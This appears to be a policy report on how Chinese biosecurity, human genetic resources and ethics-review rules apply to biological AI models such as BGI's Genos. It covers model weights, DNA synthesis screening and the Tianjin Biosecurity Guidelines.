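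Article 61 is much stricter but covers less. It bans helping others "in any way" to develop or acquire biological weapons, which could include sending model weights to someone known to be building one. The article does not mention knowledge or intent, but it lists assisting alongside instigating and financing, which suggests that it means deliberate help. It would be a stretch to apply it to a laboratory that publishes a model for everyone.

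A researcher who orders the DNA for a designed protein and puts it into a bacterium has modified an organism, so the definition clearly applies. The risk class depends on what the DNA does. An enzyme for washing powder would normally be low risk, and an individual could work on it without breaking Article 38. Building an infectious virus would be in the highest class under the 2017 criteria, so the researcher would need an institution, a suitable laboratory, and either approval or a filing.

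The government could bring model weights under closer control without amending the law. Under Article 18 of the NPC Standing Committee's text, the State Council and its departments must publish lists of materials, equipment, technologies, activities and important biological data that bear on biosecurity. Article 62 provides for a similar list of technologies that could be used to make biological weapons. A department could add a type of model to either list, but would still need a rule stating what developers of listed models must do. Export controls have separate lists and procedures.

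Article 20 also lets departments review major biological activities that may affect national security. They could presumably review the release of an unusually powerful genome model. The article does not require developers to notify them first, so they could review a model before its release only if they learned of it some other way.

The Chinese scholars Huo, Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Research on legal regulations of biosafety in the development of modern pathogenic microorganism technology* that even after the 2024 amendment, the law adapts too slowly to technologies such as gene editing and synthetic biology. They propose a mechanism for updating the rules more often. It is also unclear how the law applies to model weights, which is not surprising if it has trouble keeping up with gene editing, a technology its drafters knew about.

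### What the laboratory rules require

The law is much clearer about physical work with pathogens. China sorts pathogens into four groups, with the most dangerous in the first, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security. A separate list, first issued in 2006, sets the level of laboratory protection needed for each pathogen that can infect people.

The law's laboratory chapter is based on this system. Setting up a pathogen laboratory requires approval or a filing, and private individuals may not set one up or experiment on pathogens. Each experiment must take place in a laboratory of the right level. A high-level laboratory also needs approval from health or agriculture authorities at the provincial level or above before it works on a highly pathogenic microbe. Work on pathogens that China has never detected, or has declared eradicated, always needs approval.

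Other articles deal with theft and accidents. The police supervise high-level laboratories, whose directors must approve everyone who enters. All pathogen laboratories must have emergency plans and report leaks and thefts. Under Article 52, the authorities are to use the pathogen rules as a reference for laboratories that handle toxins.

These rules apply regardless of where the idea for an experiment came from. A virus designed by a genome model would need the same level of protection as an equally dangerous natural virus. The law covers microbes suspected of being highly pathogenic as well as those known to be, so it can apply to a designed microbe that is not on any list by name. But someone has to suspect the danger first, and a laboratory that expects the microbe to be harmless may start work at too low a level of protection.

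The Asia Centre for Health Security reports that China has rapidly expanded its laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels and now has to keep accreditation and training consistent and find long-term funding for maintenance. Other countries building such laboratories have the same needs, according to the survey.

### Who checks orders for DNA?

Researchers who design a protein usually need the DNA that encodes it, and most order it from a company, which receives the sequence as text and mails back the molecule. Synthesis screening is the company's check on these orders, and it is the last time someone other than the designer reviews the sequence before it is made into DNA. The company compares the sequence with a database of dangerous ones, checks who the customer is, and refuses or questions suspicious orders.

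Researchers at Tianjin University surveyed the Chinese synthesis industry in a project that ended in March 2025. Zhang (2025) presented the results in brief slides titled *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, and put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in the 2023 financial year, about an eighth of the world market of 7.16 billion yuan.

The survey found that companies used different software and standards. Some used a threshold of 50 DNA letters and others 200. The slides do not define the threshold, but in screening it normally means the shortest stretch that the software checks, so the 50-letter standard is stricter. The companies kept their databases locally and updated them monthly or only once a year. A company that updated annually could miss a sequence that experts had flagged eleven months earlier.

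Zhang also found day-to-day practice weak. A company can typically make a piece of DNA in one day, but screening did not happen in real time. Staff often lacked the expertise to judge an unclear result, and companies relied too much on the customer's identity when deciding whether to accept an order. Not all companies had a system for reporting suspicious orders, and they varied in how they stored samples and records.

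Chinese DNA synthesis companies applied low standards to domestic orders and high standards to international ones, and shipping DNA within China involved no special requirements. They may therefore check a university in Singapore more carefully than an unknown buyer in China.

Screening of synthesis orders appears to be voluntary in China. The Biosecurity Law does not explicitly require companies to screen orders, and the 2017 measures do not mention screening. Zhang reports that companies were worried about what a screening "mandate" would cost them, which suggests that they did not already have one. A regulator could argue that Article 35 obliges a synthesis company to screen, because it requires the company to take measures against biosecurity risks. But the article does not specify any measures, so a company could claim to have met its duty by checking the customer's name.

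Zhang describes margins in the industry as very low, which makes voluntary screening harder to sustain. A company that hires biologists to review orders has to charge more or deliver later than a competitor that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove this disadvantage within China by imposing similar costs on every company.

The lack of a screening requirement may also reflect official priorities. The Asia Centre for Health Security rates China's concern about new infectious diseases as high, but about deliberate misuse and bioterrorism as only low to moderate. It finds a limited institutional response to misuse and little emphasis on it in national strategy. Laboratory safety ranks higher than misuse, which is consistent with China having detailed laboratory rules but no screening requirement.

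### Is it enough to control the physical steps?

One could defend the law despite its gaps around model weights, because a file cannot infect anyone. A person who wants to cause harm still has to obtain DNA, grow something and test it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* calls for researchers to pay more attention to these steps. China already has binding rules on laboratories and requires permits for risky research. On this view, it should enforce those rules and let scientists share their models.

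One advantage of physical controls is that they work regardless of which model someone used, including foreign models and models already online. They also place the burden on synthesis companies and laboratories that handle dangerous material, so a student who downloads a protein model to study vanillin has no forms to fill in. If China made screening stricter next year, it would reduce the risk from every model published before then, which no rule on future uploads could do.

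These controls would probably stop many amateurs. Someone without an institution cannot legally run a pathogen laboratory or buy listed equipment in China, and a company that screens properly should refuse their order for a well-known dangerous sequence. Novices are the least able to work around a refusal, so the controls suit the risk that AI lowers the barrier to entry.

These controls are less reliable against trained people. A scientist at a respected institute already has a laboratory and a trusted name. Zhang found that companies relied too heavily on the customer's identity, so such a scientist might pass a check that would stop an outsider. The laboratory rules could still expose the scientist's project, but only if the institute supervises its staff well or an inspector happens to examine the work.

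Biological AI models also weaken screening. Software that compares orders with known dangerous sequences works best when the order resembles something in the database. Protein models can propose sequences that do not occur in nature, and a designed protein might do the same job as a natural one despite having a quite different sequence. It is unclear how often this would defeat the tools that Chinese companies use, since Zhang's slides include no test results. Monthly or annual database updates would not solve the problem, because nobody can list a sequence before someone has designed it. Screeners would need software that predicts what a sequence does, and that software would itself depend on biological AI models.

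A simpler weakness of voluntary screening is that a buyer can try another company. If nine companies refuse an order and the tenth doesn't check, the refusals have only delayed the buyer. Without a duty to report refusals, the tenth company may never learn about them. The quality of screening at the least careful company that will accept the order therefore matters more than the average quality.

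The last gap is that the Biosecurity Law governs laboratories and companies in China, while anyone in the world can download an open model from a Chinese developer. If China's share of the synthesis market is about an eighth, even a perfect Chinese screening system would leave most of the trade under other countries' rules. Some of those countries may screen more strictly than China, and some may not screen at all. A Chinese regulator who relies on physical controls to make an open release safe therefore depends partly on governments that had no say in the release.

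This may be acceptable for most of today's models, because their added risk appears small and the physical steps remain difficult. It is harder to justify for a future model that could reliably design a dangerous agent, because its weights would be available everywhere on the first day, including in places where nobody checks what people order.

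## Do the human genetic resources rules cover model weights?

China's rules on human genetic resources cover data as well as living material, so they come closer to covering model weights than the laboratory rules do. A Chinese laboratory must report to the government before it gives human genome data to foreigners or makes it available to them. No known official text applies this duty to the weights of a model trained on such data, and the duty probably does not cover ordinary weights. It could apply to a model that can reproduce the DNA sequences of people whose data it was trained on.

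### What the rules protect

Chinese law treats the DNA of the country's population partly as a national resource. The Biosecurity Law establishes state sovereignty over it, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026), an overview for drug companies. The stated aims of the State Council's regulations are to protect human genetic resources, make reasonable use of them, and safeguard public health, national security and the public interest (Article 1).

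Officials worry about foreigners taking samples without permission. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* cites the Ministry of State Security, which said overseas organisations had collected blood under the guise of tourism, research and medical testing. In 2025, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network that had smuggled out more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women and made over 30 million yuan (about US$4.5 million). The article does not explain why the buyers wanted the samples.

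The rules also aim to protect privacy. A genome can identify a person and reveal facts about relatives who never agreed to a test. The science ministry gave both reasons for special care in its ethical guidelines of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research*. The binding rules require researchers to obtain written consent and an ethics committee's approval.

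The reporting duty is poorly suited to preventing the misuse of a released model. Article 36 of the science ministry's 2023 implementing rules requires a laboratory to assess the risk that a transfer poses to the protection of China's human genetic resources, but not whether the recipient could use the data, or anything built from it, to hurt someone.

The National Health Commission now administers the system. The April 2024 amendment to the Biosecurity Law gave the commission power over approvals, reports and penalties, as Mondaq explains.

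### Blood samples and data files

The State Council calls samples of organs, tissues and cells, such as a tube of blood, "materials". It calls the data produced from them, such as a sequencing file, "information". Sending materials abroad requires the commission's approval and customs paperwork, while sending information usually requires only a report.

The State Council's definition of information, read literally, could include almost any result from a hospital laboratory. The science ministry narrowed it in 2023 by naming gene and genome data and excluding clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. The health commission's guide to prior reports (2025) adds data on RNA and on the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, along with linked details such as a person's disease or ethnicity. Other data that contain no genetic information need no report.

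### What foreigners may not do

Only Chinese institutes, universities, medical institutions and companies may collect or store these resources in China or provide them to anyone abroad. A foreign organisation that wants to study them needs a Chinese partner, and the partners need the commission's approval. Clinical trials to get a drug or device approved in China can qualify for a simpler filing if no samples leave the country.

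Under the 2023 rules, an organisation is foreign if foreigners hold at least 50% of it, or if they hold less but can control or strongly influence its decisions, including through contracts. Many Chinese internet companies have used such contracts to raise money abroad, so a company founded and run by Chinese people in Beijing can count as foreign.

The National Health Commission's draft revision of May 2026 kept only the 50% ownership test. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) thinks this could free some companies that foreign parties control through contracts from the restrictions, though officials might still examine individual cases. The change could let more technology companies collect the genomes they want to train AI models on.

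### The report and the security review

A Chinese laboratory must report to the commission and submit a backup copy before it gives genome data to a foreign organisation or opens the data for that organisation's use. The report covers the purpose, the data and its backup, the recipient and the possible risks. Under the commission's guide, the laboratory may go ahead once it has a registration number. Han Kun says this usually takes one to two weeks and compares the process to a filing.

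Transfers that might affect public health, national security or the public interest also need a security review. Article 37 of the 2023 rules requires one for these kinds of information:

- information from important genetic families, which have an inherited disease or unusual trait across at least three generations
- information from populations that have lived in isolated or special environments and have adapted physically to them
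- exome or genome sequences from more than 500 people (an exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins)
- other information that might affect public health, national security or the public interest

The threshold is more than 500 genomes, so exactly 500 would not trigger a security review on numbers alone. Experts assess the risk, and the administering ministry decides. The rules give officials 20 working days to decide on a permit, which they can extend by ten, but set no deadline for security reviews.

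The commission's draft would have changed several of these requirements:

| Requirement | 2023 rules | May 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit to collect samples for a large population study | More than 3,000 people | More than 10,000 people |
| Security review before foreigners get sequence data | More than 500 people, among other triggers | No article on security review |
| Data shared through a paper or conference | Report and backup | Depositing the data with the National Bioinformation Centre counts as the report |
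| Use of data that is already public | No stated exemption | No report or backup |

The final version took effect on 11 November 2026, the day the commission published it. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) describes tighter safeguards for personal information and biosecurity alongside simpler procedures. The restrictions on foreign organisations remain. Xinhua does not report whether the 500-person threshold survived, and the draft is not reliable evidence that it did, because the commission made changes after consulting the public. The final version has 61 articles, one more than the draft, according to Xinhua's Chinese report.

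Even if the threshold has gone, some form of security review is probably still required, because the State Council's higher-ranking regulations contain their own general requirement for one. In its explanation of the 2023 rules, the science ministry describes them as adding detail to those regulations. Removing the threshold would give officials more discretion and make developers less certain about when they need a review.

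According to Han Kun, the collection threshold rose from 500 people in a 2019 guide to 3,000 in the 2023 rules, and the draft proposed raising it to 10,000. The government seems to be easing the burden on ordinary research while keeping control over what foreigners receive.

### Are weights "information"?

The argument that the rules cover weights rests on the State Council's broad definition. Weights are data, and nobody could train a human genome model without sequences from human samples. An official could therefore call the weights data produced by using those samples, though indirectly. The 2023 exclusions for clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data would not help a developer much, because weights are none of these.

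Memorisation makes this argument stronger. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, and many genome models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next letter. Suppose a user enters the start of one participant's unusual DNA sequence and the model completes it correctly. If the model learned that sequence from the participant's data, the weights store it in some form, even though nobody could find it by reading them. An official would surely treat a compressed archive of genomes as genome data, although it isn't readable either.

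It is hard to show that a genome model has memorised a person's genome. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA, so a model can complete most human sequences correctly without having stored any particular person's. A useful test would check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a participant's rare variants than to the common versions, and compare the result with that for people whose genomes were not in the training data.

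The case against covering weights is that they are not records of people. Unlike a hospital database, a model has no entry for each person that staff can look up, correct or delete. Each participant's influence is spread over billions of numbers. If everything calculated from genomes counted as information, a published figure for how common a gene variant is in China would count too. Doctors use such figures routinely, and the state has no obvious reason to want a report on each one.

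The closest legal opinion supports this narrower reading. In *Blockbuster Debut* (2023), the law firm Han Kun reads the 2023 definition as excluding conclusions that researchers draw from genetic data, if those conclusions contain no specific gene or genome data. On that reading, researchers may share them with foreigners. The passage is about research results in general and does not mention AI models.

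The wording of later documents also fits model weights poorly. The commission's draft defines information as human DNA and RNA sequences, together with linked information such as disease, but weights are not sequences. The science ministry's ethical guidelines cover data that "can directly reflect human genetic information", in Xinhua's translation, and weights reflect the training genomes indirectly at best.

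No Chinese ministry or court is known to have given an opinion on model weights, so Han Kun's test seems the most sensible starting point. The test can also count against a developer, because a model that reproduces a participant's rare sequences on request contains specific genome data. The status of a model's weights may therefore depend on what someone can extract from them.

### Genos and the 636 genomes

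BGI says that it and Zhejiang Lab trained the first two Genos models, released in October 2025, on 636 high-quality human genomes from anonymised, public international collections. It names the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, the Human Genome Structural Variation Consortium and CEPH, a French research centre, as sources. The developers did no new human sequencing for the release and relied on the ethical approvals of the programmes that gathered the data.

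The city government's website, eHangzhou, says Genos draws on "diverse global and Chinese populations". Both accounts could be true, even though they seem to describe different datasets, because international collections include donors from Chinese populations and BGI says its 636 genomes represent ancestries from around the world.

The city may also have confused training data with test data. BGI tested Genos on the Chinese Pangenome, a collection of genomes from China, in a task about places where mutations are common, but does not list it among the training sources. Testing a finished model on a dataset does not put the data into its weights.

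Another possible explanation involves a later version, Genos-10B-v2. Zhejiang Lab trained it on additional human genomes, and the model page does not say whose they were. BGI's assurance about public data dates from the October launch, so it may not apply to v2.

If BGI's account of the original models is complete, the rules probably did not require a report before the models were released. The regulations protect China's human genetic resources, and foreigners could already obtain the data from the international collections. The 2023 rules did not state an exemption for public data, but reporting the release of data that anyone can download would serve little purpose. The commission's 2026 draft would have made that exemption explicit.

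BGI's figure of 636 counts assemblies, meaning reconstructed genomes, so it does not show that the 500-person threshold has been crossed. Researchers often make two assemblies per person, one for the chromosomes from each parent, and the number of donors may therefore be well below 636. The threshold also covers only people whose genomes are part of China's resources, who are probably a minority here.

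BGI's figures also suggest that Genos had limited opportunity to memorise individual donors' genomes. At about three billion letters each, 636 genomes contain roughly 1.9 trillion letters. The developers trained the larger model on about 2.2 trillion letters and the smaller on 1.6 trillion, so each genome passed through training about once on average. Models tend to memorise sequences that appear many times in their training data, so Genos would be much less likely to memorise a variant found in one donor than a sequence that all the donors share.

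But the larger model's size does not rule out memorisation. Its 10 billion parameters take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the 636 genomes would need nearly 480 gigabytes in a simple format. Most of that data is the same from person to person, though, so a list of only the differences would be far smaller. BGI reported no test in its announcement of whether anyone can extract a donor's DNA from the model.

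The MIT licence that BGI names and the Apache 2.0 licence on Zhejiang Lab's download page set out what the developers permit, but neither can remove a duty that the state imposes on genetic data.

In June 2026 the developers added two models built on Genos. According to BGI's *New Genos Models Simulate How DNA Mutations and Cell States Shape Gene* (2026), Genos-Mutation predicts how a change in DNA alters gene activity. Genos-Reg predicts gene activity in different cell states from DNA and data on which stretches of that DNA are open to the cell's machinery.

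The question of personal data applies more directly to Genos-Mutation, which its developers trained partly on hundreds of personal genomes matched with gene activity measurements from the same people. The commission's guide treats both kinds of data as information. BGI does not say in the announcement where these people live or whether their data was already public.

BGI offers the two models through its cloud platform, and the announcement does not mention downloadable weights. If BGI keeps the weights on its own computers, foreign users receive only predictions, and BGI can block someone who seems to be trying to extract personal data.

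### A laboratory with 1,000 Chinese genomes

Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai recruits 1,000 adults, sequences their genomes and trains a model on them. It then wants to upload the weights to Hugging Face, an American site. The laboratory has no foreign partner, and none of its participants belong to the special families or populations. The 2023 rules show what it would have to do at each stage.

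**Collecting the samples.** The laboratory needs ethics approval and written consent. It does not need a collection permit, because 1,000 people is below the threshold of 3,000. It would have needed one under the 2019 guide, which set the threshold at 500. To also run a sample bank for other researchers, it needs a separate storage permit.

A Chinese university that trains the model on its own computers in China needs no further approval under these rules. If it worked with a foreign research partner, it would need a permit for an international research project. Renting computers abroad could give a foreign company access to the genomes, and the university would then have to report before sending the files.

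It is not always clear when data has left the country. Han Kun points out that the commission's draft used the phrase "information leaving the country" without defining it. Under the CAC's guidance on data exports, data stored on a server in China counts as exported if someone abroad can view or download it, so giving a colleague abroad a password might count as an export.

On the narrow reading, the weights do not count as information, so the laboratory can upload them without telling the commission. On the broad reading, the upload opens Chinese genetic information to foreign use, so the laboratory must file a report, submit a backup and wait for a registration number. The report requires details about the recipient, but for a public download page the laboratory could only describe the website, not identify who would download the file.

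On the broad reading, the laboratory would probably need a security review too, because 1,000 people is above the threshold of 500. It could reply that the threshold applies to sequencing data, not to weights. Officials could then cite the last item in Article 37, which covers any other information that might affect national security or public health.

Uploading to a Chinese website instead would not avoid the duty if foreigners could download the file there, because the rule depends on who can use the information. Publishing the genomes alongside the weights would make the case simple, because sequences from 1,000 people are plainly information.

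Under the May 2026 draft, reporting would have been easier if the laboratory released the model with a scientific paper. Depositing its data with the National Bioinformation Centre before publication would have counted as the report. The draft did not specify whether "data" meant the weights, the genomes or both. The laboratory would have to check the final rules before relying on this option.

A laboratory that misjudges whether the rules cover its model weights could face serious penalties. The 2023 rules let officials question its managers, investigate and seize equipment. Penalties could include a fine of one million yuan or more, or a ban of over a year from work with human genetic resources, since the rules give organisations the right to a hearing before officials impose either.

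Developers would be safer asking before they upload a model. Han Kun reports that Shanghai opened a service station in late 2022 to advise on human genetic resources. A written answer about one model would not be binding nationwide, but it would give its developer more guidance than any developer is known to have now.

### Which models could the rules hold back?

The rules are most likely to delay the release of a model trained on unpublished genomes from many people in China, especially if the model can reproduce parts of those genomes. They might also delay a model trained on data from a few families with a rare inherited disease, because the security review for such data has no minimum number of people. Models trained on public international data are much less likely to be delayed.

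Protein models fall outside the rules because the science ministry excluded protein data from the definition in 2023, and the 2026 draft also excluded it. A developer could train a model on human proteins and publish the weights without reporting it. If the training data also included unpublished human DNA, officials would have to consider the DNA separately.

The human genetic resources rules do not cover models of microbes and viruses, because the genomes are not human. A throat swab from a patient with flu contains human cells along with the virus, so sending the swab abroad may require approval. But the viral genome is not human genetic information once the laboratory has separated it from the patient's DNA. The same reasoning applies to the gut bacteria in Genos-m.

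Under these rules, a model of human gene regulation that helps doctors interpret a mutation could need a security review, while a model trained to design viruses would not need even a report. A release rule meant to reduce the risk of biological weapons should do nearly the opposite. The commission could not fix this by adding viruses to its implementing rules, because higher-ranking texts define human genetic resources.

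The rules may also influence which data developers choose. Using foreign public genomes avoids most of the paperwork, though BGI does not give this as its reason for choosing them. This choice could disadvantage Chinese patients, because a model trained on few genomes like theirs may be worse at recognising which of their mutations are harmful.

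## What do the Tianjin Guidelines and ethics review ask of researchers?

The rules on human genetic resources don't cover models of microbes and viruses, but two other sets of norms are broad enough to do so. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are a voluntary code for scientists that China promotes abroad, and science and technology ethics review is a compulsory check on risky research inside China. A developer who took either seriously would think about misuse before uploading a genome model. But neither mentions biological AI models, and both leave the first judgment about risk to the developer or its employer.

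### How the guidelines came about

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct help make scientists aware of misuse, according to China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). In 2016 the two countries proposed a model code for biologists, which experts at Tianjin University had drafted. Three researchers from the university, Wang, Song and Zhang, write in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (2021) that a former chair of the convention's annual meetings suggested the guidelines' name at a 2018 workshop in the city, as a tribute to the hosts.

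The current text dates from 2021, when Tianjin University rewrote the proposal with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine. They wrote principles that a country or an institute could use to build its own code. They also drew on a set of ethical guidelines for chemists and on the academies' 2005 statement on biosecurity, according to the Center's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers*. About 20 scientists and governance experts discussed the drafts at two online workshops in spring 2021.

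Wang and colleagues report that the American State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry both supported the work, even though it was a bad time for cooperation. Amber Wang noted at the time, in *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity*, that the two governments were arguing over the origins of Covid-19 when a Chinese ambassador introduced the guidelines in Geneva.

The InterAcademy Partnership, the academies' network, endorsed the guidelines in July 2021 and encouraged its members to work them into national and institutional codes, according to its *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. China and Pakistan submitted them to the convention's members in August, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021). Brazil later joined as a co-sponsor. The sponsors wanted the next review conference,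 in 2022, to endorse the guidelines and wanted members to share how they were spreading them.

### What have BWC members adopted?

The convention's members have not endorsed the guidelines. An endorsement had broad support at the 2022 review conference, but negotiators removed it to try to reach consensus, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the convention's meetings. *What's Next?* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that the references to Tianjin disappeared. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said afterwards that the guidelines had "received wide support" (CGTN, 2022), which was probably true, but an endorsement required consensus.

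The conference did set up a working group to find ways of strengthening the convention. The group must also adopt its report by consensus, under the mandate reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence about the guidelines, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of them. China pointed out that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

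The draft was not final when the August session ended. The group had five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expired, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even if the sentence stayed in the draft, it would go to the next review conference in 2027, and it would use a weaker word than the one China asked for in 2021.

### The ten principles

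The guidelines fit on two pages. China and Pakistan annexed the full text to their working paper, and in short it asks for the following:

1. **Ethical standards.** Use bioscience for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use.
2. **Laws and norms.** Know and obey the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve them.
3. **Responsible conduct.** Keep research honest and prevent the misuse of biological products, data, expertise and equipment.
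4. **Research participants.** Protect the welfare of the people and animals in a study.
5. **Research process.** Identify and manage risks, and consider biosecurity at every stage.
6. **Education and training.** Train staff at all levels and repeat the ethics training regularly.
7. **Dissemination.** Weigh benefits against harm when publishing results.
8. **Public engagement.** Explain both the benefits and the risks of biology to the public.
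9. **Institutions.** Set up ways to monitor, assess and reduce risks in research and in its dissemination.
10. **International cooperation.** Share good practice and offer help against biological threats.

The Tianjin Guidelines define "scientists" as anyone whose work includes biological science, in companies as well as universities, and anyone who funds, manages, disseminates or oversees research. The staff who trained Genos-m would count, and so would the manager who approved its release. It is less clear whether an engineer who only adapts someone else's genome model to a new chip would count.

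### A group about to publish a genome model

Suppose a university group in Wuhan has trained a genome model on bacteria and viruses, some of which infect people, and plans to post the weights with a paper.

Principle 5 covers all stages of research, so it would have applied long before the upload. Before training, the group should have asked whether it needed the human viruses in the training data, because afterwards the only remedy may be to train the model again. After training, the group should consider what the model can do that might help someone cause harm, and under principle 9 the university should have a procedure for checking this.

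Principle 7 concerns the release itself. Scientists and journals should strike a balance between "maximizing benefits and minimizing harm". At least three decisions would be consistent with that wording:

- The group retrains the model without the human viruses and publishes the new weights.
- It publishes the paper, keeps the weights and lets approved researchers use the model online.
- It publishes everything, because it believes that existing public models are just as capable.

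The Tianjin Guidelines set no level of risk at which a group should hold a model back, and they name no test for measuring that risk. They also do not call for an outside reviewer or a written record of the decision. Two careful groups with identical models could therefore make opposite choices and both be following the guidelines.

It is also unclear whether weights count as "research findings", since they are a working tool that others can run rather than a report of what a group found. The reference to "data" in principle 3 may fit them better, but that principle calls for measures to prevent misuse without describing any. Principle 7 also relies partly on journals, whose editors can ask for a paragraph of methods to be removed before a paper is published. A group can upload its weights without any editor seeing them first.

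The Tianjin Guidelines do not require developers to publish their conclusions about the risks, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had followed them. For example, BGI could have followed principle 5 with Genos-m without saying so.

### Who uses the guidelines?

Most of the evidence of the guidelines' uptake concerns their distribution. They exist in six languages. An article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website, which argued for endorsement before the 2022 conference, reports that the Partnership and an international union of biochemists had sent the guidelines to their members. The 2024 literature review *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology* lists them among global biorisk standards, alongside the World Health Organization's laboratory manual.

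Universities, journals and funders that have rewritten their rules around the guidelines are much harder to find, as are AI developers that have applied them to a release. Some may have done so without announcing it. But China did not cite the guidelines as a basis for its own compulsory ethics review in 2023, even though it was campaigning for other countries to adopt them.

The Hague Ethical Guidelines, the chemists' code that the drafters used as a model, have done better. According to the article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website, the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention commissioned them in 2015, and major chemistry associations then built them into professional training. The article attributes this success partly to that body's support. The BWC has nothing comparable, and UNIDIR describes its support unit as having three people, with provision for one more.

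### Can a code work if nobody enforces it?

Wang and colleagues argue that biotechnology has spread so widely that states can no longer control the risks through law enforcement alone, so scientists have to take part, beginning at university. This is a reason to have a voluntary code. Such a code can also lead to firmer rules. In a statement to the 2022 conference, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) presented the guidelines as a basis on which governments, funders and publishers could write their own. For example, a Chinese funding agency could make a misuse assessment a condition of its grants, even though the guidelines themselves are voluntary.

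The argument for a code of conduct is stronger for open models than for laboratory crime. Someone who wants to make a weapon will ignore a code, but people who upload genome models usually have no such intention and may never have considered who else could use the models. A code that prompts them to think about this could change what honest developers do, and honest developers account for nearly all releases.

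The usual objection to the Tianjin Guidelines is weak enforcement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI and its governance, finds that poor funding, weak enforcement and the speed of AI development have held back international committees drafting guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology. Open release makes the problem worse because the developer gets the citations and users while others bear most of the risk. A laboratory that withholds its weights may lose influence to one that doesn't, and the Guidelines impose no penalty on the second laboratory. Honest developers might accept that loss if the Guidelines specified when withholding was necessary, but they contain no such threshold. The Guidelines are useful for teaching and as a starting point for rules, but they are a poor way to settle a disputed release.

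### China's compulsory ethics review

Researchers in China also face mandatory ethics review. The science ministry and nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued trial measures that took effect on 1 December 2023. The articles below follow the translation in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

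Under Article 4, universities, institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. An organisation must set up an ethics committee if it works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the measures do not define. BGI works in all three fields, so it would have trouble arguing that it needs no committee, though a five-person start-up that designs detergent enzymes might have a reasonable case.

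An ethics review committee has at least seven members, including experts in the subject and in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. At least five members must attend a normal review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve the project. The committee usually has 30 days to decide. It can demand changes or reject the project, and in most cases it checks approved projects again at least once a year.

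Before a project starts, its leader must assess the ethical risks. The project needs a review if it falls into one of these groups in Article 2:

- research on people, including work with their biological samples or personal data
- research on laboratory animals
- other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
- work for which another law or national rule requires a review

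A model trained on volunteers' genomes would normally belong to the first group. Unless another rule applied, a model trained on bacterial or viral genomes could belong only to the third, and only if someone recognised a risk. The project leader assesses the risk first, using a method that the organisation's own committee has written, so a team that regards its virus model as harmless software may never apply for review.

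The measures set no fines. Article 47 lists breaches, such as starting work without a required approval or faking documents, and leaves the penalties to other laws and regulations. Higher authorities investigate when an organisation or its head is suspected of a breach.

### Which projects need a second review?

Some projects also need approval from outside experts. After the committee's first review, the organisation applies to a provincial authority or the relevant ministry, which appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. Two-thirds of the panel must agree, and follow-up checks take place about every six months afterwards. The organisation must also register the project on a national platform.

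A project goes to a panel only if it involves an activity on an official list. The 2023 measures list seven activities. Separate measures for AI, issued in 2026, list three, which are translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). All three repeat items from the 2023 list almost word for word.

| Activity on the 2023 list | On the 2026 AI list? | Could work on a biological AI model qualify? |
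| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthesising new species with a major impact on health, values or the environment | No | Only if the team also makes the organism |
| Developing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells | No | No |
| Altering the genetic material of human germ cells or early embryos | No | Only if the team also edits the cells |
| Clinical studies of brain implants | No | No |
| Human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health | Yes | Very unlikely |
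| Algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion | Yes | No |
| Highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk | Yes | Perhaps, if the model directs an automated laboratory |

Neither list mentions biological AI models, genome data or pathogens. The first item, on synthesizing new species, comes closest. Officials could apply it to a group that used a genome model to design a new virus and then built the virus, although a biologist might object that a new strain is not a new species. Designing the virus on a computer, or publishing the model used to design it, would not be synthesis.

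The gap looks more serious now than it did in 2023. According to CBW Events, the chair of the BWC working group opened its August 2026 meeting by citing recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. China could close this gap without a new law, because both sets of measures allow ministries to adjust the lists as needed. For example, the science ministry could add the development of models that can design infectious agents, and outside experts would then have to review such projects.

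### What the AI ethics rules of 2026 add

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments adopted the AI measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and published them in early April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a trial "guideline" in English, but they impose duties. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, life and health, public order or the environment, which could include work on protein models.

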